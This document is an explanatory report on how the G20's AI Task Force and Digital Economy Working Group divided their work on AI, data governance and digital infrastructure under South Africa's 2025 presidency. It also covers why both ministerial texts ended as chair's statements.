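# The G20 AI Task Force and the Digital Economy Working Group under South Africa's 2025 Presidency

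## How the G20 handled AI before 2025, and why South Africa added a task force

The Group of Twenty (G20) brings together nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union to discuss economic policy. South Africa was the first African country to hold its presidency, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. During that year, two G20 bodies worked on artificial intelligence (AI). The Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG) is a standing group of officials that also covers internet access, digital government and small firms. For its presidency, South Africa created the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development (the AI Task Force). Each body's work led to a ministerial statement at the end of September 2025, and parts of both went into the declaration that leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November.

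### How the G20 produces a text

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Leaders have met since the 2008 global financial crisis. The members account for around 85% of world output, by the G20's own estimate. The forum has no permanent secretariat and no staff. One member holds the presidency for a year, draws up the agenda in consultation with the others and hosts the summit. The previous and next holders of the presidency assist it. In 2025 these were Brazil and the United States.

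In the survey and discussions behind the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), members reaffirmed their commitment to keeping the G20 an informal body that has no charter or treaty and decides by consensus. Nothing it adopts is therefore legally binding, and its commitments last only as long as governments choose to honour them. A majority of members said in the same review that poor continuity from one year to the next had made the G20 less effective.

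The G20's work runs in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks lead the Finance Track. Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, run the Sherpa Track, which covers subjects such as health, trade and digital policy. Both tracks have working groups, where officials from the relevant ministries sit with guest countries and international organisations, according to the G20's website. These officials negotiate a text, their ministers adopt it, and the sherpas then decide how much of it to carry into the leaders' declaration. Decisions are made at the ministerial stage, or not made if countries are too divided, according to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2024). Much of the bargaining is over by then. In 2024 the DEWG's officials had settled their wording on AI two days before the ministers met, G20 Brazil (2024) reported.

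Any member can hold up a sentence at any of these stages, so the G20 issues more than one kind of document. A ministerial declaration is a text that every member has accepted. The presidency issues a chair's statement (or chair's summary) on its own authority, usually because members could not agree. India combined the two in the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023), from a digital ministers' meeting in Bengaluru. All members agreed to everything except paragraph 24, on the war in Ukraine. That paragraph stood as the chair's summary, with footnotes in which Russia rejected it and China objected to digital ministers discussing geopolitics. Brazil kept the two separate a year later. Its digital ministers' meeting adopted a full declaration, and the Brazilian G20 Presidency (2024) put the disagreements over Ukraine and Gaza into a one-page chair's statement. A chair's statement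 can therefore mean that talks on the main subject failed, or only that the chair set one dispute apart so that members could agree on the rest.

A presidency also publishes many documents that nobody negotiates line by line. It asks knowledge partners, meaning international organisations or research bodies, to write papers and tools, which ministers may then "welcome" or simply record as the presidency's own. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025), Brazilian diplomat Marcelo Martinez told a July 2025 session that Brazil's year chairing the DEWG involved more than 50 people from more than 15 Brazilian organisations and produced eleven documents. He said only one of them was a G20 product, and cited this to show how hard consensus is to reach.

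### How AI became a subject for the DEWG

Digital policy entered the G20 in 2016 under China's presidency. Germany followed in 2017 with the first meeting of digital ministers and a Digital Economy Task Force of officials. It was this task force that prepared the G20 AI Principles, which ministers attached to the G20's 2019 statement on trade and the digital economy in Tsukuba, Japan. There are five:

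- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The G20 ministers took their AI principles from a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and described them as non-binding. Later presidencies mostly reaffirmed the principles and added examples. In 2020, Saudi Arabia collected national policies that put the principles into practice, and in 2021, Italy looked at how small firms and start-ups could adopt AI.

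Under Italy's presidency in 2021, G20 digital ministers used their Trieste declaration to turn the Digital Economy Task Force into the DEWG and give it terms of reference. The group meets at least twice a year, and the presidency sets the agenda with the consensus of members. Its job is to share information and views on digital policy and seek a common understanding, not to write rules. Because other G20 bodies already discussed digitalisation within their own mandates, ministers told the DEWG to keep to digital economy topics, including the public sector, and to avoid duplicating work. AI in banking or schools could therefore fall to other G20 bodies.

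Indonesia's 2022 presidency treated AI as one emerging technology among several, according to *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), a comparison of four presidencies by Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab and its partners. The digital ministers' meeting under India's presidency in 2023 did not make AI a priority either. Its three themes were security, skills and digital public infrastructure (DPI). The ministers described DPI as a set of secure, interoperable digital systems that governments and companies can share to deliver services to a whole society under suitable laws and rules. The basic examples are digital identity, digital payments and consent-based data sharing. According to Carnegie India's *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023), few people had thought agreement on DPI possible seven months earlier. Members reached it partly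 by calling DPI an "evolving concept" that countries could adapt and even name differently, and by making the accompanying framework voluntary.

AI still reached the summit that year. The New Delhi leaders' declaration included a passage headed "Harnessing AI Responsibly for Good and All", in which the leaders favoured governance that would leave room for innovation. AI could therefore get into a leaders' text without going through the digital ministers, which is relevant to 2025.

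Brazil then made AI one of the DEWG's four subjects for 2024, alongside connectivity, digital government and the integrity of online information. In the G20's 2024 Maceió declaration, the most developed text on digital policy that South Africa inherited, ministers committed themselves to universal and meaningful connectivity. This means that everyone can get online and have a "safe, satisfying, enriching and productive online experience at an affordable cost". Guidelines annexed to the declaration, written with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, propose measuring the connection's quality, availability for use and price, as well as devices, skills and security. Networks reach about 95% of the world's population, yet a third of humanity is offline. In Brazil, according to Martinez, about 90% of people count as connected but only 20% have meaningful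 connectivity.

The Maceió ministers reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles, added UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and promised to use AI "for good and for all". They endorsed policies that were both risk-based and innovation-friendly, wording that members with very different laws could accept. The newer element was attention to who benefits from AI. Ministers were concerned that AI could widen gaps between and within countries, and they asked for datasets that reflect more languages and cultures. They also called for cooperation on training, research and voluntary technology transfer on mutually agreed terms.

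The Policy Innovation Lab says Brazil's presidency had a bolder programme, including mandatory audits of high-risk systems and a publicly funded "CERN for AI". But its account draws on papers from the G20's think-tank network as well as official texts, and neither idea appears in the seven paragraphs on AI that ministers agreed.

In the same declaration, ministers welcomed South Africa's plans for further work on AI, DPI, small firms and connectivity in 2025, and renewed the DEWG's terms of reference. They did not mention a second body, so in September 2024 members had good reason to expect that AI would stay in the DEWG.

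### The concept note and the three task forces

When South Africa took over the G20 presidency in December, its *G20 South Africa Presidency Concept Note and Calendar* observed that the G20 had so far discussed AI mainly in the DEWG, and proposed a task force on the subject. The task force was one of three, all time-bound and meant to cut across the working groups and both tracks.

| Task force | Sherpa Track work it would draw on | Finance Track work it would draw on |
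|---|---|---|
| Inclusive economic growth, industrialisation, employment and reduced inequality | Employment, development, trade and investment, women's empowerment | Framework Working Group, on the global economy |
| Food security | Agriculture, energy transitions, trade and investment, development, climate | International financial architecture, infrastructure |
| AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development | Digital economy, employment, environment, education, culture, research, trade, agriculture, information integrity | The track in general |

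The G20 had task forces on health financing, hunger and poverty, and climate change before South Africa's presidency, and the DEWG had itself been one for four years. The presidency counted task forces among the innovations that had made the G20 more efficient and inclusive. A task force makes sense for the other two subjects because each involves more than one ministry. Food prices, for example, depend on harvests, which agriculture ministries deal with, but also on exchange rates and commodity speculation, which they do not.

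South Africa took up AI partly because it thought the G20 should contribute its views while international bodies were still working out their responses. Governments had spent years on principles and were moving on to implementing them and training people. The UN General Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, and UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital cooperation.

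The presidency's argument dealt more with inequality. It cited a 2021 ITU figure of 2.9 billion people without internet access, and warned that even connected countries in the global South could end up supplying raw data and cheap digital labour while importing the finished products. It listed the obstacles these countries faced as inadequate infrastructure, a concentrated market, too few skilled people, weak research institutions and gaps in regulation. The African Union had a continental AI strategy that needed outside support, and an African presidency was a chance to find it. This reasoning led to the plans for an "AI for Africa" initiative and a facility to help countries write technology policy.

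The third and most ambitious strand was data governance. The presidency argued that because AI systems depend on data, members needed to agree on principles for its quality, diversity and protection. It wanted to move away from what it called an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" and towards community control and a fairer division of the data's value. Earlier G20 texts had been far more cautious. Ministers had usually endorsed both the free flow of data across borders and respect for national laws in the same sentence, and left each government to reconcile them.

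Most of this is a case for doing more on AI, but a weaker case for a new body, since the DEWG had already taken up connectivity, skills and representative data at Maceió and could have gone further. Only the argument about reach requires a task force. The DEWG belongs to the Sherpa Track and has instructions to stay out of other groups' areas of work. The presidency's calendar placed the AI Task Force in both the Sherpa and Finance Tracks, so finance officials could take part. The task force could also combine other working groups' conclusions about AI in jobs, farming or education in a single high-level statement. A one-year task force was also procedurally easier, because it had no existing terms of reference to amend, while widening the DEWG's remit would have required consensus on new ones.

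The task force gained no extra authority. Members would still have to agree on any joint declaration, and any declaration would still be non-binding. The task force would also last only one year, so it could not check what happened afterwards.

The presidency also kept AI on the DEWG's agenda. Its issue note for the group, *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)*, lists "equitable, inclusive and just" AI as one of four priorities and mentions data governance repeatedly. The original calendar had the DEWG and the AI Task Force meeting almost back to back: online in February, in Gqeberha in April, in Hoedspruit in June and in Cape Town in September. This spared delegations some travel and suggests that the presidency expected many of the same people to attend both sets of meetings. The calendar included a September meeting of digital ministers but no separate ministerial meeting for the task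 force.

By November 2025 the G20 had more than 20 working groups and several task forces, and governments complained in the G20@20 review of overlapping discussions and a growing administrative burden. One recommendation, which the South African Presidency published without necessarily endorsing, was that future task forces should operate under the relevant working group to keep the work coherent and avoid duplication. For AI, that group would most likely have been the DEWG. Because the DEWG is part of the Sherpa Track, a task force under it would have found it harder to bring in the finance ministries.

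## How the two bodies divided the work in 2025

The DEWG spent 2025 preparing guidelines and measurement tools for governments on AI and three other subjects. The AI Task Force dealt only with AI and the data it depends on. It planned to launch two programmes that would outlast the presidency and to bring together other G20 groups' conclusions about AI. Both bodies worked on data governance and on helping countries write AI policy. South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) hosted both.

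### The DEWG's four priorities

G20 South Africa's issue note, *Digital Economy Working Group*, set out the group's programme, beginning with connectivity. Many low- and middle-income countries have broadband coverage of over 90%, but fewer than 20% of their people use the internet. Twenty per cent is the estimated threshold at which internet use starts to help the whole economy grow. The presidency attributed the gap to the price of phones and data, weak digital skills and lack of awareness, among other things. It promised a workshop on statistics and financing, a paper on ways to provide connectivity, and a framework for measuring the effects of universal connectivity and finding ways to fund it. It also planned to pilot the framework, starting by connecting government institutions.

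The presidency continued India's and Brazil's work on digital public infrastructure (DPI). It was concerned that people who were already well connected would get most of the benefit unless governments had enough money, staff and regulation. It planned a survey of countries' experience, a tool for governments to assess their own readiness, blueprints for particular sectors, templates for cost-benefit analysis and governance guidelines.

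The third priority, small firms, covered both start-ups that could build new services on top of DPI and tiny businesses, often in the informal sector, that barely use digital technology. The presidency argued that going digital would make informal firms visible to the state, which could then offer them relief, training and finance. It promised a showcase of innovative firms, two workshops and a paper on the future of the sector.

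The fourth priority was AI. The presidency's main concern was bias in systems trained on data that leaves out most Africans. It planned workshops on inequality and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), a toolkit for reducing AI-related inequalities, and guidelines to help small firms and researchers get data. It also wanted to identify the key elements of national AI strategies and regulation.

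### The task force's programme

The task force's planned outputs were fewer and more ambitious than the working group's. In its concept note, the Presidency proposed an AI for Africa initiative to speed up the African Union's continental AI strategy. G20 members and companies would support the initiative with voluntary contributions, including help in kind. A Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) would help countries write strategies, policies and laws. The task force would also hold two high-level workshops, one on data governance and one on ethical uses of AI, and produce a report on best practices from the second. Finally, it would produce a high-level statement drawing on the work of all the groups that dealt with AI.

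At the first meeting, South Africa added a third workshop to the programme, on AI in science, according to *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). It also planned AI training for African women and an AI for Africa conference alongside the ministerial meeting. At the second meeting, members discussed another workshop, on digital skills for civil servants.

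It is less clear how many of these workshops took place. Harmse reports in *G20 Task Force Three*, an article in South Africa's Farmer's Weekly, that the task force held all three announced in February. But the article relies heavily on the concept note, and only the data governance workshop appears in the task force's closing statement, the G20's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (2025).

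The table compares the main plans with the results reported in that statement and in the DEWG's own, the *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (G20, 2025). Research ICT Africa, an African think tank, is one of the most frequent partners.

| Subject | Responsible body | Planned output | Delivered output | Knowledge partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | DEWG | Framework on impact and funding, with a pilot | Universal and Equitable Digital Inclusion Framework | Research ICT Africa, ITU, Development Bank of Southern Africa |
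| Value of DPI | DEWG | Cost-benefit templates | DPI Public Value Measurement Framework | Research ICT Africa, ITU, UN Development Programme (UNDP), African Union Commission, Digital Impact Alliance, University College London, University of Cambridge |
| Governance of DPI | DEWG | Guidelines | Guidelines for Integrated Governance of DPI | The same seven |
| Small firms | DEWG | Paper on their future, showcase, workshops | Two foresight studies, on small firms and on African venture capital | ITU |
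| AI and inequality | DEWG | Workshop and toolkit | Workshop and toolkit | UNESCO |
| Access to data | DEWG | Guidelines for small firms and researchers | Guidelines | Research ICT Africa |
| National AI strategies | DEWG | Key elements of strategies and regulation | No separate document in the annexes | – |
| Help with AI policy | AI Task Force | TPAF | TPAF established | UNESCO |
| AI in Africa | AI Task Force | AI for Africa initiative and conference | Initiative and conference | African Union |
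| Data governance | AI Task Force | High-level workshop | Workshop, paper on priorities, toolkit | African Union, UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, Research ICT Africa, UNESCO |
| Digital skills of civil servants | AI Task Force | Workshop | Issue brief | UNESCO |
| AI across the G20 | AI Task Force | High-level statement | Chair's statement | – |

The DEWG produced work under each of its priorities, but less than it had planned. For instance, the seven documents annexed to its statement do not include the readiness tool or the sector blueprints for DPI.

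### How the DEWG's tools work

Research ICT Africa's *Universal and Equitable Digital Inclusion Framework* describes a way to find out why people are offline. It covers supply (whether there is a network), demand (whether people use it) and enabling conditions such as governance and finance. If a signal reaches nearly everyone in a district but few people go online, more masts will not help much, and the government should look at the price of phones or at digital skills.

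Network companies know where their masts are, but data on why people stay offline is harder to get because it requires household surveys. Research ICT Africa describes its After Access surveys as the only nationally representative data on demand in Africa. South Africa's digital minister, Solly Malatsi, said in June that "we cannot address what we do not measure," in a speech that appears in Research ICT Africa's *Minister Malatsi sets bold digital agenda at G20 Working Group meeting* (2025).

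Research ICT Africa's *DPI Public Value Measurement Framework* covers benefits that an ordinary budget assessment would miss. It divides them into direct, dynamic and market-shaping effects, which governments measure before and after they introduce a system. The University of Cambridge, one of the partners, had published a framework with the same three categories in April 2025, in *The economics of shared digital infrastructures*.

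Suppose a country spends $100 million on a digital identity system. Before the launch, officials record what an identity check costs, how many adults have bank accounts and how many companies offer digital payments. Four years later they measure the same things again. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

- **Direct effects** are improvements in the service itself. An identity check used to cost the government $5 and now costs $1. At five million checks a year, the government has saved $80 million over four years. On this measure alone, the system has still lost $20 million.
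- **Dynamic effects** appear as other organisations start to use the system. Banks accept the digital identity when they check new customers, and the share of adults with an account rises from 40% to 55%. The welfare ministry uses it to find people who are missing out on grants.
- **Market-shaping effects** usually take longest. Cheaper customer checks allow new payment companies to compete with the banks. Street traders who now have a record of their sales register their businesses and borrow money to expand.

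A finance ministry might cancel the system if it saw only the first result but extend it if it saw all three. But comparing before and after cannot prove that the system caused the change, because cheaper phones could also have brought people into banking. Officials could separate the two effects by comparing regions that received the system early with those that received it late.

The wider benefits also depend on people using the system. Few organisations in Africa and the Caribbean use digital identity for customer checks on a large scale, according to *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure* by UNDP officials Opp and Massally (2025). If the banks in the example kept asking for paper documents, most of the dynamic effects would never appear.

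Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for integrated governance of DPI* covers the rules and institutions around digital public infrastructure (DPI). Once banks, hospitals and the tax office all rely on one digital identity, no single ministry can decide who may see the data or who must fix a failure. The guidelines therefore address data governance, coordination between institutions, staff capacity and the policy measures available to governments. They build on the Indian and Brazilian presidencies' work on DPI, which had left a gap on data governance. Both the guidelines and the measurement framework are voluntary.

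UNESCO's toolkit on AI and inequality is for officials who write AI policy, and covers the process from design to deployment. Its starting point is that an AI system is likely to work less well for groups largely missing from its training data, and that decisions based on the system can deepen their existing disadvantage. An online workshop on the subject took place on 4 and 5 June. UNESCO also wrote a toolkit on data governance, which went to the task force. According to CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation*, this was a general UNESCO product, developed with the telecoms industry body GSMA and others, and UNESCO planned a version for the G20.

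### Where the remits met

The two bodies overlapped most on data governance. The DEWG worked on practical problems, such as how ministries could exchange data and how small firms could get enough data to build AI. The task force had the more general job of finding common principles. At its second meeting, members discussed data quality, privacy, security and ethical use, aiming to bring national standards closer together.

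The closing statements of both bodies mention shared pools of data and a level playing field for small firms. The task force went further on who should gain from data. In its discussions, it addressed consent and compensation for rights holders and encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, including where they extract value from a country's data.

On national AI policy, the DEWG planned to identify what a good strategy should contain, while the task force planned a facility, the TPAF, to help governments write one. Advisers at the TPAF could have used the DEWG's findings, but the DEWG did not annex a separate document on the subject, so the TPAF became the main output for both bodies.

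Plans for work on useful applications of AI may have moved from the DEWG to the task force. A list of DEWG outputs on the G20 website, apparently earlier than the issue note, includes examples of AI serving the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Those examples are not in the issue note, but the task force planned a workshop on much the same subject. The deepfakes workshop was in the DEWG's programme, but both bodies included it in their closing statements.

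The two bodies also relied on many of the same organisations. The task force thanked nine knowledge partners by name, and all but the International Labour Organization are also on the DEWG's list. Research ICT Africa helped to write three of the DEWG's annexes and the task force's paper on data governance, and also published the guidelines on access to data. The overlap probably kept the documents consistent, but it also meant that a separate task force brought in few new institutions. One addition was Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI research community, whose participation Opp and Massally welcomed.

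### The meetings from February to June

The task force was due to meet online on 13 and 14 February, just after the DEWG, but met on 25 and 26 February instead. Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general at the DCDT, chaired the meeting, and South Africa's science and foreign ministries also took part. Members had not yet settled the task force's terms of reference, which they discussed at the second meeting. According to CAIDP, the proposed scope and objectives were "in principle well received" there.

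Both bodies met in Gqeberha in April. The calendar had allotted 8 to 10 April to the DEWG and 11 and 12 April to the task force, but the South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi invites media to the G20 Digital Economy Working Group* gave one set of dates, 7 to 11 April, for both. The invitation also combined their names as the "Digital Economy Working Group Task Force on AI", and SAnews, the government news agency, repeated this in *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025).

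Malatsi opened the two meetings with a single speech. In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group and Task Force*, he included AI that reflected different languages and cultures among the DEWG's four priorities, and left regulatory approaches and safety standards to the task force's discussions. The two bodies' work still overlapped, because the DEWG's issue note also covered regulation and the task force also took up languages.

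Deputy minister Mondli Gungubele opened the task force's session later that week. He joked in *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development* that delegates would have noticed the city's wind "in the past few days", so many of them had evidently already been there for the DEWG.

The June meetings were in Limpopo province. Malatsi opened the DEWG meeting on 9 June, a day earlier than planned, and told delegates about the task force and its September conference. The task force was scheduled to meet on 13 and 14 June.

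### The task force as coordinator

By the Limpopo meeting, the DCDT was describing a bigger role for the task force. Gungubele said in *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation* that it had become the "nerve centre" for AI across every G20 working group, with a duty to "coordinate, track, and advise". It would map where AI significantly affected other groups' subjects and make sure that G20 texts took consistent positions on AI. He added that the aim was not to centralise control. The task force had no authority to instruct other groups, so it depended on their cooperation.

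He gave tourism as an example. The Tourism Working Group had proposed a hackathon to find uses of AI that would improve travel and make it more sustainable. The DCDT, the Western Cape government and a national training institute supported the event.

This is weak evidence of coordination by the task force. The idea came from the tourism group, which had chosen AI as a focus area on 5 March, according to SAnews' *South Africa successfully hosts key G20 Working Groups and Task Force Meetings* (2025). The task force had met only once by then. The help came from a South African ministry, which could have offered it without a task force.

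There is little sign of coordination with other groups either. The task force's final G20 statement was meant to draw on all the working groups, but it names only the DEWG, and its annexes do not include the map of AI's effects. The task force may have advised other groups informally, but no published record shows any of them changing its plans or wording as a result.

There is even less evidence that the Finance Track was involved, although bringing in finance officials was the best reason for having a separate body. The presidency had wanted the data governance workshop to find common ground between the Sherpa and Finance Tracks, but the ministries for digital technology, science and foreign affairs ran the task force. Gungubele did not mention the finance ministry when he praised these ministries' cooperation in April, and the task force's closing statement does not refer to the Finance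 Track. Finance officials may still have attended some meetings.

*The economics of shared digital infrastructures* urges finance ministries to take a strategic role in digital public infrastructure and to stop judging each digital project separately. The Public Value Measurement Framework, which came from the DEWG rather than the task force, could help them do that.

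## Two ministerial statements on consecutive days

The South African G20 Presidency originally planned for the AI Task Force's officials to finish in Cape Town on 19 September 2025, without a ministerial meeting. It planned for digital ministers to meet on DEWG business on 25 and 26 September. Of the three task forces, only the one on inclusive growth had a ministerial meeting in the original calendar.

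South Africa later changed the plan. Ministers met in Cape Town on Monday 29 September for the DEWG and on Tuesday 30 September for the task force. The G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy*, a list kept at the University of Toronto, still has the old dates next to the new ones. No published document gives a reason for the change.

Japan sent Shibuya Toshihiko, a deputy director-general at its economy ministry (METI), to the meetings on both days, according to METI's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025), so not every delegate at the ministerial meetings was a minister. About 50 start-ups presented their products at a side event, probably the showcase the DEWG had planned.

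### What the task force added

The DEWG's statement is eleven pages long and deals with AI last of its four priorities. The task force's G20 statement is seven pages long. The presidency attached the DEWG's statement to it as Annex 1 and introduced the task force's own subjects as "additional key themes":

- data governance as a foundation for equitable AI
- AI for the public sector
- scientific research and development in AI
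- integrity of information
- multilingual and multicultural representation in AI
- the AI for Africa Initiative
- the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF)

Under this plan, the DEWG's text would give the general position on AI and the task force's would cover whatever it left out. But the presidency also opened the task force's statement with four paragraphs of general principles, and took much of the wording from the text in Annex 1.

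| Subject | DEWG, 29 September | AI Task Force, 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to governance | Risk-based, human-centric, development-oriented and innovation-friendly | The same sentence |
| UN resolutions of 2024 | Welcome for both | The same welcome, with a mention of the Global Digital Compact |
| Deepfake workshop | "The G20 members" took part | "Some G20 members" took part |
| National regulation | Respect for "sovereignty in the digital environment" | Explicit right of each jurisdiction to regulate AI |
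| Data across borders | Support for "data free flow with trust" | A point from the discussions, in an annex |
| Languages | Local-language models, representative datasets | Datasets in local and indigenous languages, with fair payment |
| Public services | Passing mention | Separate passage, including civil servants' skills |
| Science | Brief mentions of research | Separate passage on international cooperation |
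| Bias and auditing | Commitment to address bias and develop auditing tools | No mention |
| Environment | Support for efforts to reduce AI's impact | Only the general aim of "sustainable" AI |

Some of the repetition was deliberate. In June, Gungubele had called for uniform language on AI across the G20's documents. Reusing sentences from the DEWG statement in the task force's text was also safe, because officials had just spent four days negotiating them. But the repetition added nothing formally, since the presidency had attached the whole DEWG statement.

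The two passages on deepfakes are nearly identical, except that the task force's refers to "some" members. In both, the members who took part in the workshop are also the ones "noting with concern" the threat to reliable information, so the DEWG's wording can suggest that the whole G20 shared this concern, while the task force's attributes it to only part of the membership. *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda*, by the think tank Research ICT Africa, lists participants from TikTok, the UN, the OECD and South Africa's information regulator, among others, but does not identify the member governments that attended. The presidency may have changed the wording to correct a mistake, or a member may have asked for the change.

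The task force's statement is weaker than the DEWG's on cross-border data flows. "Data free flow with trust" is Japan's name for letting data move between countries when there are safeguards that people can rely on. Japan had promoted the idea since the 2019 Osaka summit and argued for it again in Cape Town, according to the Digital Agency's *Result of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in South Africa*. In the DEWG's statement, the meeting "reiterated" the idea's importance, while the task force's statement mentions it only in Annex 2, as something that came up in discussion. The task force's boldest points on data, about compensation for rights holders and contributions from technology companies, are in the same annex, so they are also more a record of discussion than a position.

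The task force's most substantial addition was on languages and culture. The DEWG had encouraged AI models in local languages, and the task force also considered what the communities that supply the material should get in return, including fair payment and respect for local ownership and traditional knowledge. Its passage on science was more specific than the DEWG's about what researchers need, such as computing power, accessible data, training and funding. The explicit statement of a right to regulate was new, but it mostly confirmed what governments could already do.

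The task force's statement omits some of what the presidency had planned. In the concept note, the presidency promised a declaration committing the G20 to "resource-efficient and environmentally friendly" AI, but the only specific sentence on AI's environmental impact is in the DEWG's statement. The concept note also listed employment among the subjects the task force would draw together. The task force's statement does not discuss jobs, although the presidency thanked the International Labour Organization for its help.

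### How the declaration failed

In July, Research ICT Africa still expected the DEWG's work to end in a ministerial declaration, but it had noticed that international tensions were making it harder to agree on how to regulate advanced technologies.

The fullest public account of what happened next is Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025). The think tank had helped prepare the material under negotiation, so it was not neutral, but it followed the talks at first hand. Officials met from 22 to 25 September to go through the draft declaration paragraph by paragraph. The United States did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start, it said it disagreed with substantial parts of the text and saw little value in negotiating line by line. It recommended that South Africa issue the text as a chair's statement instead.

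The other delegations carried on, and everyone present eventually accepted a text. The article's title comes from the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee. Research ICT Africa thought the text was lumpy and contradictory but defended it, arguing that camels survive where horses do not. At the ministerial meeting on 29 September, the US representative "effectively vetoed" the text, and South Africa issued it as a chair's statement.

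The published record does not show which passages the United States opposed. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) also names the country as having rejected the declaration. The think tank regretted that the outcome did not formalise "rights-centric AI governance" or "digital and data justice", but these were its own priorities and not necessarily what the United States objected to. In 2026, when the United States held the presidency, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" in their statement on innovation. This suggests that the words "risk-based" alone were not the problem in Cape Town.

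It is also unclear whether any other country refused the final text. The think tank Research ICT Africa, in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements*, blamed unnamed "key G20 Member States", in the plural, for a "collapsed compromise". This is hard to reconcile with its account of a text that everyone in the room had accepted. It may have meant countries that weakened the draft earlier in the week. In a G20 (2025) list of the presidency's successes, South Africa's foreign ministry named no objectors to the DEWG's or the task force's text. For energy, it named the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye as not supporting the chair's summary.

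Even less is known about the task force's text. Research ICT Africa's account of the veto covers only the DEWG, and no published source explains who objected on 30 September or whether members had negotiated the text line by line. US opposition is the most likely explanation, because the two texts shared much of their wording and the meetings were a day apart. In his speech that day, Malatsi called AI a priority for "most countries across the G20", according to the Department of Communications & Digital Technologies' *Minister Malatsi Opens G20 AI Task Force* (2025). The word "most" suggests that he knew support was incomplete, but it does not show which countries were the exceptions.

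Chair's statements were common that year. The foreign ministry counted twelve ministerial meetings that ended with a chair's statement and nine that produced negotiated documents, some with a chair's summary as well. The food security task force was among the nine, so a temporary body could produce a negotiated text.

In July, according to the G20, development ministers adopted a declaration by consensus while Argentina reserved its position on parts of it. That approach would not have worked in Cape Town if the United States opposed having any joint declaration. South Africa could instead have listed the members that supported the text, as it did for the 17 that endorsed the chair's summary on energy. The DEWG's statement has no such list, so readers cannot tell how many members had accepted the wording.

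Leaders adopted a declaration in November despite a US boycott. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola argued that an invited country's absence could not paralyse the forum, according to Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025). That argument would have been harder to make on 29 September, when a US representative took part in the meeting and objected.

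### Traces of the drafts

The published texts look like declarations hastily converted into statements. Ministers usually write "we" in a declaration, while South Africa mostly wrote "the meeting" here, but several uses of "we" remain. The most important is "We will promote access to computing power in African countries", in the task force's statement. In a declaration, this would have been a promise by every member, but only South Africa formally backs it here.

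The list of annexes that G20 South Africa published with the DEWG's statement still contains the drafting note "EU: Mismatch of Annexes from para 39". The published paragraphs have no numbers, so the note must come from an earlier draft. It concerns numbering rather than policy and doesn't show who opposed the text, but it confirms that the EU was commenting on details of the draft. Part of the mismatch remains, since two studies on small firms and venture capital are both called Annex 4 in the text but are Annexes 4 and 5 in the list.

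The final paragraph also changed late. Research ICT Africa quoted a version that began "We are grateful" and listed eight knowledge partners. The published version has "The meeting expressed its gratitude" and lists fifteen.

### Reactions to the statements

Research ICT Africa was disappointed by both the veto and the negotiations before it. It said the first draft had stronger language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the global South, but delegates diluted much of this and preferred to reuse wording from earlier presidencies. South Africa made compromises to win everyone's agreement. When the United States then rejected the declaration, there was no opportunity to restore the stronger language.

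The first draft is not public, so it is difficult to check how much delegates removed, but some narrowing is visible. The DEWG's priority changed from "equitable, inclusive and just" AI at the start of the year to "equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable" AI by September. Research ICT Africa also wrote that South Africa's agenda had covered the whole AI supply chain, including exploitation in mining and the work of labelling data and moderating content. Neither statement mentions the people who do these jobs.

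The complaint about human rights is less convincing. The DEWG's G20 statement mentions human rights under all four of its priorities, so the main loss was the members' formal endorsement. Research ICT Africa also exaggerated the loss when it contrasted the chair's text with "a binding commitment", because a ministerial declaration would not have been legally binding either.

The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was more positive. In its statement to the task force's ministerial meeting on 30 September, it supported the chair's statement and thought the task force had addressed priorities that developing countries in the G20 had championed. It welcomed the right of countries to regulate AI, the AI for Africa Initiative and the TPAF, and wanted the United Nations to keep a central role in AI governance.

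Some of the South Centre's praise, though, was for wording that is not in the published text. It welcomed the "equal participation" of all nations in shaping AI, whereas the final version has "meaningful participation", a weaker demand because a country can take part meaningfully without having an equal say. It also praised a passage on biases and data inequalities that "perpetuate invisibility and discrimination". The task force's statement has no such passage, and the DEWG's commitment to address algorithmic bias is worded differently. The South Centre probably worked from an earlier draft. If so, someone softened the text late in the process, but there is no record of who asked for the change.

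Malatsi did not mention the failed declaration in his published speech to the digital ministers, *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*. He described the year's frameworks and initiatives as ones "we have agreed upon" and told delegates that they had shown multilateral cooperation to be "not only possible, but powerful". He may have written the speech before he knew the outcome. The next day, according to iAfrica, he set out the task force's themes in the same order as its statement and warned that AI without strong oversight could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust".

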